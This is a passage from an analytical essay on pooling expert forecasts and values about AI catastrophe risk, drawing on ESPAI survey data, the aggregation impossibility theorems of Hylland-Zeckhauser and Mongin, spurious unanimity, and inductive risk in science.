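The first two rows both treat the answers as values, but one figure is nearly double the other. The two methods rest on different ideas of fairness. Averaging the factors gives patient people most of the influence over the distant future, while the median lets a majority decide in the same way at every horizon.

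The median can jump here too when experts fall into two camps. If nine of twenty experts give a discount rate of 1% and eleven give 4%, the median is 4%, and $1,000 in a century is worth $18 today. If two of the eleven switch to 1%, the median falls to 1% and the value rises to $368. Averaging the experts' discount factors instead gives $176 before the switch and $211 after it. A government that plans to use the figure for decades probably shouldn't accept such a jump, even though a voter might accept it as the normal result of a close election.

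### What the gap between mean and median can show

The gap between ESPAI's mean and median risk estimates may not show what kind of disagreement lies behind it, although the results of Drupp and colleagues' survey seem to support reading it that way. The table lists their results next to the ESPAI dates.

| Question | Type | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | Value | 1.10% | 0.50% |
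| Loss of value as people get richer | Mostly value | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| Safe interest rate | Forecast | 2.38% | 2.00% |
| Economic growth | Forecast | 1.70% | 1.60% |
| Years until an even chance of HLMI (ESPAI, 2023) | Forecast | 1,310 | 20 |

Among the economists, the gap is proportionally larger for the two value questions than for the two forecasts. This pattern does not hold in general, since the pure forecast in the last row has by far the largest gap.

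The gap between the mean and the median depends only on how the answers are distributed. Answers on pure time preference are skewed because zero was both the most common answer and the lowest, so the other answers could only raise the mean. Risk estimates are skewed in a similar way. The five invented experts' forecasts have a mean of 17.2% and a median of 5%. If the same five numbers were the highest risks of catastrophe that five people would accept, the mean and median would be the same, even though the answers would express values rather than forecasts.

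A gap of zero between the mean and the median is equally uninformative. If ten experts say 1% and ten say 4%, the mean and the median are both 2.5%, a rate that none of them gave. The two groups could disagree about forecasts or about ethics.

Changes in the gap between the mean and the median are no better as a guide. Portfolio reports that the median ESPAI risk estimate doubled between 2023 and December 2024. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, so the gap shrank from about 11 points to 8. Nothing suggests that researchers' values converged over that period. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next while the mean hardly changes.

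Which of the two ESPAI figures to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what a typical AI researcher thinks should use the median, while an official calculating expected losses may have reason to start from the mean. Both treat the question as a forecast, so knowing that the disagreement is about facts does not settle which figure to use.

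## Why beliefs and values cannot always be averaged separately

An official deciding whether to allow a new AI system needs to know how likely it is to cause a catastrophe and how bad the catastrophe would be. The official could pool survey respondents' probabilities, separately aggregate their utilities, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. This approach is natural and allows different methods for facts and values, but it can select an option that every respondent opposes.

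Suppose the system is either controllable, in which case it succeeds, or uncontrollable, in which case it causes a catastrophe. Two experts, Xenia and Yusuf, both value success at 1 and stopping the project at 0. The value of proceeding is then

(1 − risk) × 1 − risk × loss

| | Risk | Loss | Value of proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenia | 1% | 50 | +0.49 |
| Yusuf | 50% | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Averaged risk and averaged loss | 25.5% | 25.25 | −5.69 |

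Xenia thinks a catastrophe would be terrible but is very unlikely. Yusuf thinks it has a 50% chance of happening but would be only half as bad as success would be good. Both would proceed with the project, but an official who averaged their probabilities and values separately would stop it.

Averaging the inputs separately gives the same result as pairing each risk with each loss and averaging the four answers.

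| | Xenia's loss (50) | Yusuf's loss (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Xenia's risk (1%) | +0.49 | +0.985 |
| Yusuf's risk (50%) | −24.5 | +0.25 |

The −24.5 outweighs the other three values. It combines Yusuf's risk with Xenia's loss, and neither expert holds that combination of views.

The conflict disappears if the official asks each person for the highest risk they would accept, instead of the loss. Xenia would proceed at any risk below 2.0% (1 in 51), and Yusuf at any risk below 66.7%. Their average limit is 34.3%, which is above their average risk estimate of 25.5%, so the official would proceed. In a choice between proceeding and stopping, this method never goes against a unanimous group, because if each person's risk estimate is below their own limit, the average estimate is below the average limit. The same is true of the medians.

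But the method can fail when there are other options. Suppose the choice is between two projects:

- The *control project* develops ways to restrain the system. It is worth 1 if the system is uncontrollable and nothing otherwise.
- The *trial project* abandons the system at no cost if it is uncontrollable. Otherwise it has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of an equally bad catastrophe through misuse.

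An average limit of 34.3% corresponds to a loss of 1.91, which gives the last row of the table.

| | Control project | Trial project |
|---|---|---|
| Xenia | 0.01 | −4.06 |
| Yusuf | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Averaged risk and averaged limit | 0.26 | 0.53 |

Both experts prefer the control project, but the official would choose the trial.

### Two impossibility theorems

No cleverer formula avoids the problem for every decision. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved this for procedures that combine beliefs and values separately. They assume that:

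- Each member has probabilities and utilities, and the group chooses by maximising expected utility.
- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities depend only on the members' utilities.
- If all the members have the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an option if every member prefers another. Economists call this the *Pareto principle*.

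In symbols, the group's probabilities are p₀ = F(p₁, …, pₙ) and its utilities are u₀ = G(u₁, …, uₙ), with F(p, …, p) = p. Hylland and Zeckhauser prove that F must then be dictatorial to satisfy the Pareto principle, meaning that it always returns the probabilities of one particular member. If that member were Xenia, the group would put the risk at 1% no matter what Yusuf learned.

It might seem that the mistake is to combine beliefs and values separately. But Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result without that premise. Mongin's theorem concerns one group with fixed opinions and an observer who may form a view in any way at all. It assumes that:

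- Each member *i* ranks options by expected utility, V_i(f) = Σ p_i(s) × u_i(f(s)), where *f* is an option, *s* is a possible state of the world and f(s) is the outcome of the option in that state.
- The observer ranks options in the same way, with some probabilities p₀ and utilities u₀.
- If V_i(f) > V_i(g) for every member, then V₀(f) > V₀(g).
- The members' probabilities and utilities are sufficiently different.

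The observer must then copy both the probabilities and the utilities of a single member. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows that two members are "sufficiently different" whenever their probabilities differ and their utilities are neither the same nor exact opposites after rescaling. Xenia and Yusuf meet both conditions.

A stronger version of the Pareto principle rules out even dictatorship. It requires the observer to prefer an option if one member prefers it and no other member prefers the alternative. An observer who copies Xenia breaks this rule whenever Xenia is indifferent and Yusuf is not.

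### Why the theorems hold

The proof begins like Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities. If the observer ranks options by expected utility and respects unanimity, V₀ must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. With stopping fixed at 0, this means that for every state *s* and outcome *x*,

p₀(s) × u₀(x) = a₁ × p₁(s) × u₁(x) + a₂ × p₂(s) × u₂(x)

The left side is one probability multiplied by one utility. The right side is a sum of two such products, and usually no single pair of numbers can reproduce it in every state. The table shows the result when Xenia and Yusuf get equal weights.

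| | If uncontrollable | If controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on success | 0.255 | 0.745 |
| Weight on catastrophe | −0.375 | −24.875 |
| Loss relative to success | 1.5 | 33.4 |

Xenia is nearly certain that the system is controllable, so her strong aversion to catastrophe counts mostly in that state. To respect both experts, the observer would have to treat a catastrophe as 33.4 times as bad as success is good if the system is controllable, and 1.5 times as bad if it is not. An expected-utility maximiser has to use the same ratio in both states. The observer can meet both requirements only if one expert has zero weight, or if the experts have the same probabilities or the same utilities.

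In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin considers letting the value of an outcome depend on the state. The weighted sum then works for any group, but the observer no longer has a definite view of the risk, because the same choices fit many different probabilities. For example, doubling a state's probability and halving the utilities within it leaves every choice unchanged. When Mongin adds assumptions that make the probabilities definite again, limited forms of dictatorship return.

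### Agreement for opposite reasons

Another response is to deny that a group must always follow its members' unanimous preferences. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons.

Mongin's example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in a flood of foreign goods and customs, and they welcome the end of a way of life they consider backward. The rest value that way of life and expect only a little extra trade, which would not threaten it. Both groups want the bridge, and an international organisation has offered to pay for it. Mongin argues that the organisation should not treat the two groups' agreement as a reason to build.

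The argument is that a decision-maker needs reasons, and a bare preference isn't a reason. If the only reasons available are those of the people involved, and these conflict, the decision-maker has to judge between them, even though the people agree on the conclusion.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give a starker case in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two men agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each must think he has more than a five-in-six chance of winning. They can't both be right, and if they had similar beliefs they wouldn't fight.

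Xenia and Yusuf's agreement is fragile in the same way. If Xenia accepted Yusuf's estimate of the risk, she would value proceeding at −24.5 and oppose it. But if Yusuf accepted Xenia's estimate, both would still favor proceeding, so the fragility of their agreement does not make stopping the right choice. Mongin likewise holds that spurious unanimity leaves the question open.

Mongin extends the argument to cases with no factual dispute. In another version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it dislikes. Mongin again thinks their agreement should not count. His argument is less convincing here, because no discovery about the bridge would make either group regret its choice. People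 who want different things often have to settle for a package that each can accept, as the delegates do in Newberry and Ord's imaginary parliament. The objection to spurious unanimity is strongest when at least one party must be wrong about the facts.

### Unanimity when people share probabilities

Gilboa and colleagues keep the Pareto principle only for cases where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. They call an option a *lottery* if everyone agrees on the probability of each possible outcome. Under their restricted condition, if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too.

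This condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities and utilities are both weighted sums of the members':

p₀ = λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ

u₀ = α₁u₁ + … + αₙuₙ (plus a constant)

The λ weights add up to 1. The condition alone allows zero or negative weights, so further conditions are needed to give everyone a positive weight. Together, these conditions restore the natural procedure of pooling the probabilities linearly and taking a weighted sum of the utilities.

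A rule about shared probabilities also constrains the group's probabilities for events on which people disagree. The proof starts with an event to which everyone gives a 50% chance. Everyone is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Under the rule, the group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a 50% chance. Gilboa and colleagues assume that people can divide events as finely as they like, and show from this that the group's probability for *every* event must be a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities.

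The restricted condition doesn't apply to Xenia and Yusuf's agreement, because they disagree about the risk, so the official may average their inputs and stop the project. If they both put the risk at 1%, the averaged loss would make proceeding worth 0.74, the average of their own valuations (0.49 and 0.985). When people agree on either the risk or the loss, averaging the other input always gives the average of their valuations. Averaging can therefore reverse their shared conclusion only if they disagree about both.

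Gilboa and colleagues point out that the statistician Howard Raiffa discussed a similar panel in 1968. Every expert preferred one option, but averaging their probabilities and utilities led to a different choice. Raiffa thought it was correct to follow the averages.

### Objections to the restricted condition

Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose a system will fail if and only if it has two separate flaws. One auditor has found the first flaw and thinks there is a 25% chance of the second. Another has found the second and thinks there is a 25% chance of the first. Both put the risk of failure at 25%, and both would deploy the system if a failure were twice as bad as success is good. The restricted condition therefore requires the group to favor deployment, but the auditors' combined evidence shows that the system is certain to fail.

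Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, call this problem *complementary ignorance*, a term from earlier work by Mongin and Pivato. It would be solved here if the auditors talked before giving their final estimates, because each would mention the flaw they had found. Respondents to a survey like ESPAI answer alone, so they can't share what they know in this way.

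Pivato and Tchouante also object to deriving both weighted sums from one condition. They see no reason why one theorem should solve both the problem of combining beliefs, which is about evidence, and the problem of combining utilities, which is about ethics. Their alternative for utilities relies on events whose probabilities almost everyone must agree on. Two people who disagree widely about next year's average temperature will still both give about a 10% chance that its sixth decimal place is a 7. If the group respects unanimity only for options that depend on events like this, its utilities must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, but its probabilities can be anything. An official who accepts this can add up utilities and still pool the forecasts with whichever rule suits the evidence.

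Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to update correctly on new evidence, and concludes that the group should average utilities arithmetically and probabilities geometrically. With equal weights, this gives Xenia and Yusuf a pooled risk of 9.1% and a pooled loss of 25.25. Proceeding is then worth −1.4, so the group still rejects it against both their preferences.

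The theorems may be too restrictive in requiring everyone to have a single probability. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, discusses people who have a range of probabilities and prefer one option to another only if it is better at every probability in the range. If Xenia's range for the risk is 0.5% to 20% and Yusuf's is 10% to 60%, a planner can respect both by using probabilities from the overlap, 10% to 20%. If the ranges don't overlap, the planner has to ignore one of them.

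Nakamura then proves that overlap is not enough if people find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. The planner can give everyone some weight only if they all share a most plausible probability. If Xenia's is 1% and Yusuf's is 1.1%, the planner again cannot give weight to both. People with the same range can also agree for different reasons. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which two politicians have the same set of probabilities and still reach a spurious agreement.

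### Inputs or recommendations

A survey organiser therefore has to choose whether to aggregate *inputs* (forecasts and ratings of outcomes) and calculate the best policy from them, or to aggregate *recommendations* (what each respondent thinks should be done).

Recommendations can be combined without a simple vote. *A theorem for Bayesian group decisions* gives conditions under which the value of an option to a group is a weighted average of its expected utilities for the members. With equal weights, proceeding is worth 0.37 to Xenia and Yusuf as a group. This method never overrules a unanimous group, but it doesn't give the group one probability and one set of values, so an official who used it couldn't tell the public what risk the decision assumed.

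Recommendations are easier to collect, and they can include knowledge that the organisers didn't think to ask about. Many of the experts in Drupp and colleagues' survey, for instance, departed from the textbook discount-rate formula because of things it leaves out. An AI researcher might similarly oppose a licensing scheme because it would be easy to evade, even if their forecasts and ratings seem to support it.

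However, recommendations can hide the evidence that matters most. Sobel (2014) asks whether a decision-maker who rejects everything the experts recommend must be irrational. The example of the two auditors shows that they need not be, because both auditors recommend deployment, but someone who knew both their findings would stop it.

Recommendations also reflect the experts' values, which deserve no special authority when the whole public bears the risk. An official can instead combine the experts' forecasts with ratings from a citizens' panel. If the panel puts the loss at 5, proceeding is worthwhile if the risk is below 16.7%. The arithmetic mean of the experts' risk estimates is 25.5%, so the official would stop, even though both experts recommend proceeding. With the geometric mean of odds, the risk is 9.1% and the official would proceed. The decision now depends on how best to pool the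 forecasts, which is a question about evidence.

For AI policy, inputs are therefore a better basis than recommendations when experts' forecasts are informative but their values may differ from the public's. Recommendations are more useful for practical details, such as whether a rule is enforceable, and when respondents can't express their reasons as numbers.

If organisers collected both beliefs and values, they could check for spurious agreement by recalculating each person's preferred policy with everyone else's forecasts and seeing whether it changes. Xenia's preferred policy would change under Yusuf's forecast, but Yusuf's would stay the same under Xenia's.

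The same check matters for majorities, which Mongin considers the more familiar form of the problem in politics. Most ESPAI respondents favor more safety research, but they may fear quite different things, so this majority could split when a government had to decide which research to fund.

Looking for a new option can be more useful than choosing between the methods. Suppose a test lowers the payoff by 0.1 and always reveals whether the system is uncontrollable. Testing first is worth 0.89 to Xenia and 0.40 to Yusuf, so both prefer it to proceeding immediately. It is worth 0.65 with their averaged inputs, so the official would choose it too. Only someone with Xenia's forecast and Yusuf's values would gain by skipping the test, and the gain would be less than 0.1.

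## When factual and value disagreement cannot be told apart

Rewording a survey question often separates experts' forecasts from their values, as with the question about the five outcomes of HLMI. But sometimes one answer fits several combinations of beliefs and values equally well, or a value judgement has shaped the forecast before the respondent states it.

### One recommendation, many beliefs

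Two researchers sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Zora puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% and thinks it would be 100 times as bad as success would be good. Amir puts the risk at 50% and the loss at 1.1 times the benefit. If success is worth 1 and a pause is worth 0, going ahead is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to Zora and 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05 to Amir. In general, someone who follows expected value will support the pause if

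loss > (1 − risk) / risk

The loss has to exceed 99 at a risk of 1%, 9 at a risk of 10%, and 1 at a risk of 50%. A signature shows only that the signer's risk and loss satisfy this condition.

Like Xenia and Yusuf's agreement, this one may end if the two people adopt the same forecast. If both accepted a pooled risk of 10%, Amir would no longer want a pause.

Asking about more policies helps less than one might expect. Suppose a safeguard would make any catastrophe 5% less bad. Zora would now go ahead (0.99 − 0.95 = +0.04) and Amir still would not (0.5 − 0.52 = −0.02), so their answers to this question would differ. But someone who put the risk at 50% and the loss at 1.01 would give the same answer as Zora to this and every similar question.

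Economists call this an *identification problem*, because different beliefs and values produce the same choices. It arises whenever the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world. The expected value of an option is

value = Σ p(s) × u(s, outcome in s)

where p(s) is the probability of state *s* and *u* is how good the outcome is in that state. Pick any positive number a(s) for each state. Multiply each probability by its a(s), divide all the utilities in that state by the same a(s), and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Every option's value changes by the same factor, so the person's choices stay the same. To turn Zora's 1% into 50%, multiply the probability of the catastrophic state by 99 and divide her loss by 99.

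Bets do not solve the problem. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) describes a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. He thinks her chances are even, but he would enjoy money only half as much if she died, so he would be indifferent between $100 if she lives and $200 if she dies. An observer who assumed that money means the same to him either way would conclude that he gives her a 67% chance. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he would bet only on her survival, and the observer would conclude that he was certain of it. His choices in both cases satisfy every axiom of the standard theory of how choices reveal beliefs. Baccelli shows that we can firmly conclude from them only that someone who cares what they would receive in an event thinks the event is possible.

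Extinction is an extreme version of this case. A researcher who refuses to bet on it may still think it likely, because nobody would be alive to spend the winnings.

The best remedy is to ask people how they would choose if the probabilities were different. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) gives axioms that let an analyst work out both probabilities and utilities from such answers, provided the answers are consistent with the person's actual preferences. If asked to suppose that the risk is 10%, Zora would still want a pause and Amir would not. By varying the supposed risk, the analyst would find that Zora changes her mind at about 1% and Amir at about 48%, and could calculate from this that their losses are 100 and 1.1. The analyst could then infer their actual risk estimates from their choices about real policies.

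The Institute for Security and Technology did something similar, though more roughly, when it asked survey respondents for both a tolerable risk and a forecast. But nobody can observe a choice made under imaginary probabilities. As Baccelli argues, any complete solution needs evidence beyond choices, and an analyst who accepts that could simply ask people what they believe. ESPAI's forecasts come from asking people directly, so the identification problem does not undermine them, but it does undermine attempts to infer a risk estimate from a signature, a vote or a career. It also makes behaviour a poor check on stated probabilities. Someone who says the risk is 20% and keeps working at an AI company may not believe the 20%, or may think the benefits justify it.

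### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call words like "cruel" and "courageous" *thick concepts* because they both describe and evaluate. "Disempowerment" and "doom" work the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a risk as existential if it would permanently keep civilisation from the "technological, moral, or cultural heights" it might otherwise reach. Estimating the chance of that requires some view of what counts as a moral height.

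Even the term "extinction" is hard to apply when AI successors replace humans. Suppose three researchers all see a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, a 20% chance that people gradually stop having children and leave the world to AI systems that carry on human science, art and languages, and a 75% chance that people stay in charge. A survey then asks them for the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

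| | Does replacement count? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bella | Yes, the human species is gone | 25% |
| Carlos | No, the successors are humanity's heirs | 5% |
| Dora | Unsure, even chances | 15% |

People who agree about the history of Latin disagree in a similar way about whether it died or turned into Italian. The disagreement about successors involves values because what Bella and Carlos count as the end of humanity depends partly on what they think is worth preserving. Dora's 15% is the strangest figure because half of the probability she gives to replacement reflects doubt about how to classify it, not about what will happen.

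Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, studies the same difficulty in scientific findings such as "long commutes are associated with lower well-being". She calls an empirical claim about causes or correlations a *mixed claim* if the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgement. Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends handling such claims by making the definition a condition. The commuting claim would become "if well-being means satisfaction with life, long commutes are associated with less of it". An AI survey could similarly report a 25% chance of doom if doom means that no biological humans are alive, and 5% if it means that they have left no successors.

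Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which definitions to study, which is a value judgement. She also thinks leaving that choice to philosophers or voters wastes what scientists have learned about values from studying the facts. For example, developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to children's well-being because they knew what institutions do to orphans. Peters replies that researchers could use the definition most people hold, or report how many people hold each one, and that whoever makes the choice can still consult the scientists.

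The conditional version seems right for AI surveys, because it lets readers with different values use the same forecasts. It also fits Alexandrova's advice to make hidden value judgements explicit, check whether the results hold despite disagreement about them, and consult the people affected. If the risk were 5% under one definition and 6% under another, readers could use the estimates without first settling the argument about successors.

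But even a careful definition can contain another thick concept. Carlos might accept replacement only if people chose it freely. If they chose it after decades of advice from persuasive AI systems, observers could agree about what was said in every conversation and still disagree about whether the choice was free. A survey can avoid words like "free" by asking only whether any member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. That question is clear, but it omits much of what Carlos and Dora care about.

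### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't accept a claim without making a value judgement. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how improbable an uncontrollable chain reaction had to seem before the Manhattan Project's scientists would set off the first atomic bomb.

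If a survey asked AI researchers whether they accept that AI threatens human survival, two who both put the risk at 5% could give opposite answers.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists should not accept or reject claims. Suppose a laboratory is 99% sure that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That may be good enough for a vet who treats pet monkeys but far too little for a doctor who treats children. Any single verdict would be wrong for one of them, so the laboratory should report the 99% and let each decide. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that stating a probability means accepting the claim that it is correct. Jeffrey answers that scientists needn't accept that claim either, but concedes that the difficulties with the view "may be fatal".

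ESPAI follows Jeffrey's advice by asking for probabilities. This works well for respondents with a definite degree of belief, but many people's beliefs about extinction are vague. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion, partly by considering the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. Respondents face the same problem when a survey accepts only a single number. Someone whose confidence lies between 1% and 10% has to choose one figure, and may enter 10% because an underestimate seems more dangerous.

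Values can also enter earlier, during the research itself. *Inductive risk* is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim, and Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that researchers face it throughout the research process. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals, a looser threshold for statistical significance misses fewer real dangers but raises more false alarms. Researchers face similar trade-offs when they classify unclear data and interpret their results. Douglas thinks values affect which errors a researcher is willing to risk but do not count as evidence for a claim.

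An expert on AI risk might face such a choice when building a model. Suppose Emil thinks a takeover requires four things: developers build a system capable of it, the system has dangerous goals, the safeguards fail, and people cannot recover. He gives each a 50% chance. If the four are independent, the risk is 6.25%. If each makes the next more likely, raising the chance of each later one to 80%, the risk is 25.6%. The evidence doesn't settle which assumption is right, and Emil chooses the second because he would rather raise a false alarm than miss a disaster. A colleague with the same evidence who worries more about false alarms chooses the first, and the survey would record their difference as a fourfold disagreement about a fact.

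Climate scientists have a harder version of this problem. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that their probabilities depend on models that many people have built up over decades, and that values guided many choices that the evidence left open. In his view, nobody can now work out how each choice affected the results or correct for it. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, thinks that Winsberg exaggerates, because modellers often choose for practical reasons, such as already having code for one process and not another.

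Parker also points out that values have less influence on coarse estimates than on precise ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66%. Its 2007 report judged that warming was likely to fall between 40% below and 60% above the average of the models' projections. A somewhat different set of models would often have left such a judgement unchanged.

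Emil and his colleague could likewise both report a range of 6% to 26%, which would remove the apparent disagreement. An official who would act at any risk above 3% could decide from that range, but one whose threshold is 10% could not. As Parker notes, critics such as Douglas argue that even someone who reports a range has to judge that any remaining error in it is tolerable.

*Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable if the choice of method adds little uncertainty about the probabilities, and if people are unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand the results. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores may nearly meet both conditions. Estimates of extinction by 2100 do not meet the first, and the publicity around them makes it doubtful that they meet the second.

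### Forecasts that include the response

A forecast of catastrophe is partly a forecast of what people will do to prevent it. Suppose two experts agree that the risk is 2% with strict rules on AI and 30% without them. If one expert thinks strict rules are 90% likely and the other thinks they are 30% likely, their overall risk estimates are 4.8% and 21.6%. The estimates differ because the experts disagree about what voters and governments will care about, even though they agree about the technology.

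That is still an empirical disagreement, since how people will vote is a fact about the future, but respondents' values can easily influence it. Someone who thinks strict rules are obviously right may expect others to eventually agree, and so give a lower risk than a colleague who cares less.

Readers can also misuse the result. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that some optimists presumably expect governments to ban or curb the technology. An official who treats their low risk estimates as a reason not to regulate would remove the reason those estimates were low.

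Sometimes no single published figure can be right. Suppose the risk is 30% without strict rules and 2% with them, and the government will adopt the rules if, and only if, the published risk is at least 10%. Publishing 30% then lowers the risk to 2%, while publishing 2% leaves it at 30%. A published figure can be right if the government responds more gradually. For example, if the chance of strict rules is five times the published risk, up to 100%, publishing 12.5% gives the rules a 62.5% chance, which makes the risk 12.5%. But that figure doesn't show that the rules cut the risk from 30% to 2%, which is what the government most needs to know.

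Climate researchers have a good solution. They separate uncertainty about their models from "scenario uncertainty", under which *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) lists future political agreements. The IPCC accordingly gave a separate range of warming for each emissions scenario. ESPAI's main extinction question specifies no policy. In the Harvard version of the question, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the word "unimpeded" may have led people to leave regulation out of their forecasts. A clearer version would describe two or three policies and ask for the risk under each.

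Conditional answers can mislead too, because governments may act only after something has gone wrong. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and strict rules halve the risk in either case.

| | Risk without rules | Risk with rules | Chance of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| AI is fairly safe | 2% | 1% | 10% |

Across all futures, the risk is 18.1% in those with strict rules and 5.8% in those without them. A correct answer to "what is the risk if governments adopt strict rules?" would therefore make the rules seem to triple the danger. Survey designers should instead ask what would happen if a government adopted the rules next year for reasons unrelated to any new evidence of danger.

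Some policies are also hard to imagine without also imagining other changes to society. If AI caused a series of disasters and no government reacted, people's priorities would have to be very different from today's, and each respondent may picture a different society.

### Answers meant to have an effect

Respondents know that journalists and officials will read the results. One researcher believes the risk is 5%, expects officials to halve whatever experts tell them, and enters 10%. Another also believes the risk is 5% but fears that a high figure would lead to rules that delay new medicines, and enters 1%. The survey records a tenfold disagreement between two people who make the same forecast but want different things. Anonymity doesn't remove the incentive, because both want to influence the headline figure rather than protect their reputations.

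An analyst can at least bound the error that misreporting could cause. If no more than 5% of respondents misreport their beliefs, the mean of respondents' actual beliefs is within five percentage points of the published mean. For the December 2024 ESPAI, that would be between about 13% and 23%. The median of their actual beliefs would lie between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the published answers. Organisers could also tell a random half of respondents that the results will go to policymakers and the other half that only researchers will see them, provided that both statements are true. A difference between the groups would show that the audience affects the answers.

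Thinking about readers can lead experts to report their views more accurately. According to Parker, some climate researchers oppose publishing very precise probabilities partly because decision-makers might take them at face value and choose badly. She also finds that experts sometimes publish estimates they would not fully endorse as their own view. A survey could ask respondents whether their figure is what they believe or just the output of a model.

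*Motivated reasoning* is harder to detect, because the respondent sincerely believes the answer. A researcher who has spent twenty years on AI may find the arguments for safety more convincing than they are, and someone who has built a career on warning about AI may find them less convincing than they are. Randomly assigning respondents to different audiences would not reveal either bias. The most promising check is to compare people's preferences with their errors on questions whose answers are now known. If those who want faster development had also underestimated AI-assisted cyberattacks by more than their colleagues did, wishful thinking would be a plausible explanation, though they might also have known less about computer security.

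### What an analyst can still report

An analyst who can't tell which reading respondents had in mind can still put bounds on the mean estimate. The five invented experts' estimates, from A's 0.1% to E's 60%, have a mean of 17.2%. Suppose some of them count replacement by AI successors as a catastrophe and others do not, and nobody knows which. On the narrow reading, which excludes replacement, the estimates of those who counted it are too high, so the mean is at most 17.2%. On the broad reading, which includes it, the other estimates may be too low, so the mean is at least 17.2%.

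A few follow-up questions can narrow these limits considerably. The analyst should ask D and E first, because their answers account for 80 of the 86.1 percentage points in the five answers combined. Suppose both say they counted replacement and would otherwise have answered 8% and 25%. The narrow mean must then lie between 6.6% and 7.8%. If A, B and C also say that replacement would not change their answers, the analyst can report both readings in full.

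| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement counts | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| Replacement does not count | 7.8% | 5% | 2.7% |

The next step is to check whether the difference affects the decision. Suppose again that a safeguard would prevent a loss of $1 trillion on either reading. If it costs $10 billion, it is worth buying in all six cells, so the official doesn't need to decide whether AI successors would be humanity's heirs. At $30 billion it is worth buying in five cells, and at $100 billion in only one. At $100 billion, the official has to settle both what counts as a catastrophe and how to pool the answers.

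The second choice is also partly a value judgement, because the evidence rarely settles which pooling rule is best and the rules err in different directions. Using the mean lowers the chance of missing a danger that only E has noticed, but raises the chance of wasting money on E's mistakes. An analyst choosing a headline figure has to judge which error is worse, much like Rudner's scientist.

An official who picks the mean because a catastrophe would be terrible, and then multiplies it by the $1 trillion loss, counts the badness of the catastrophe twice. The multiplication already accounts for the loss, so the choice of pooling rule should rest on the evidence as far as possible. Where the evidence doesn't settle the choice, organisers can make it less arbitrary by announcing the rule before they see the answers and publishing the anonymised data so that readers can apply a different rule.
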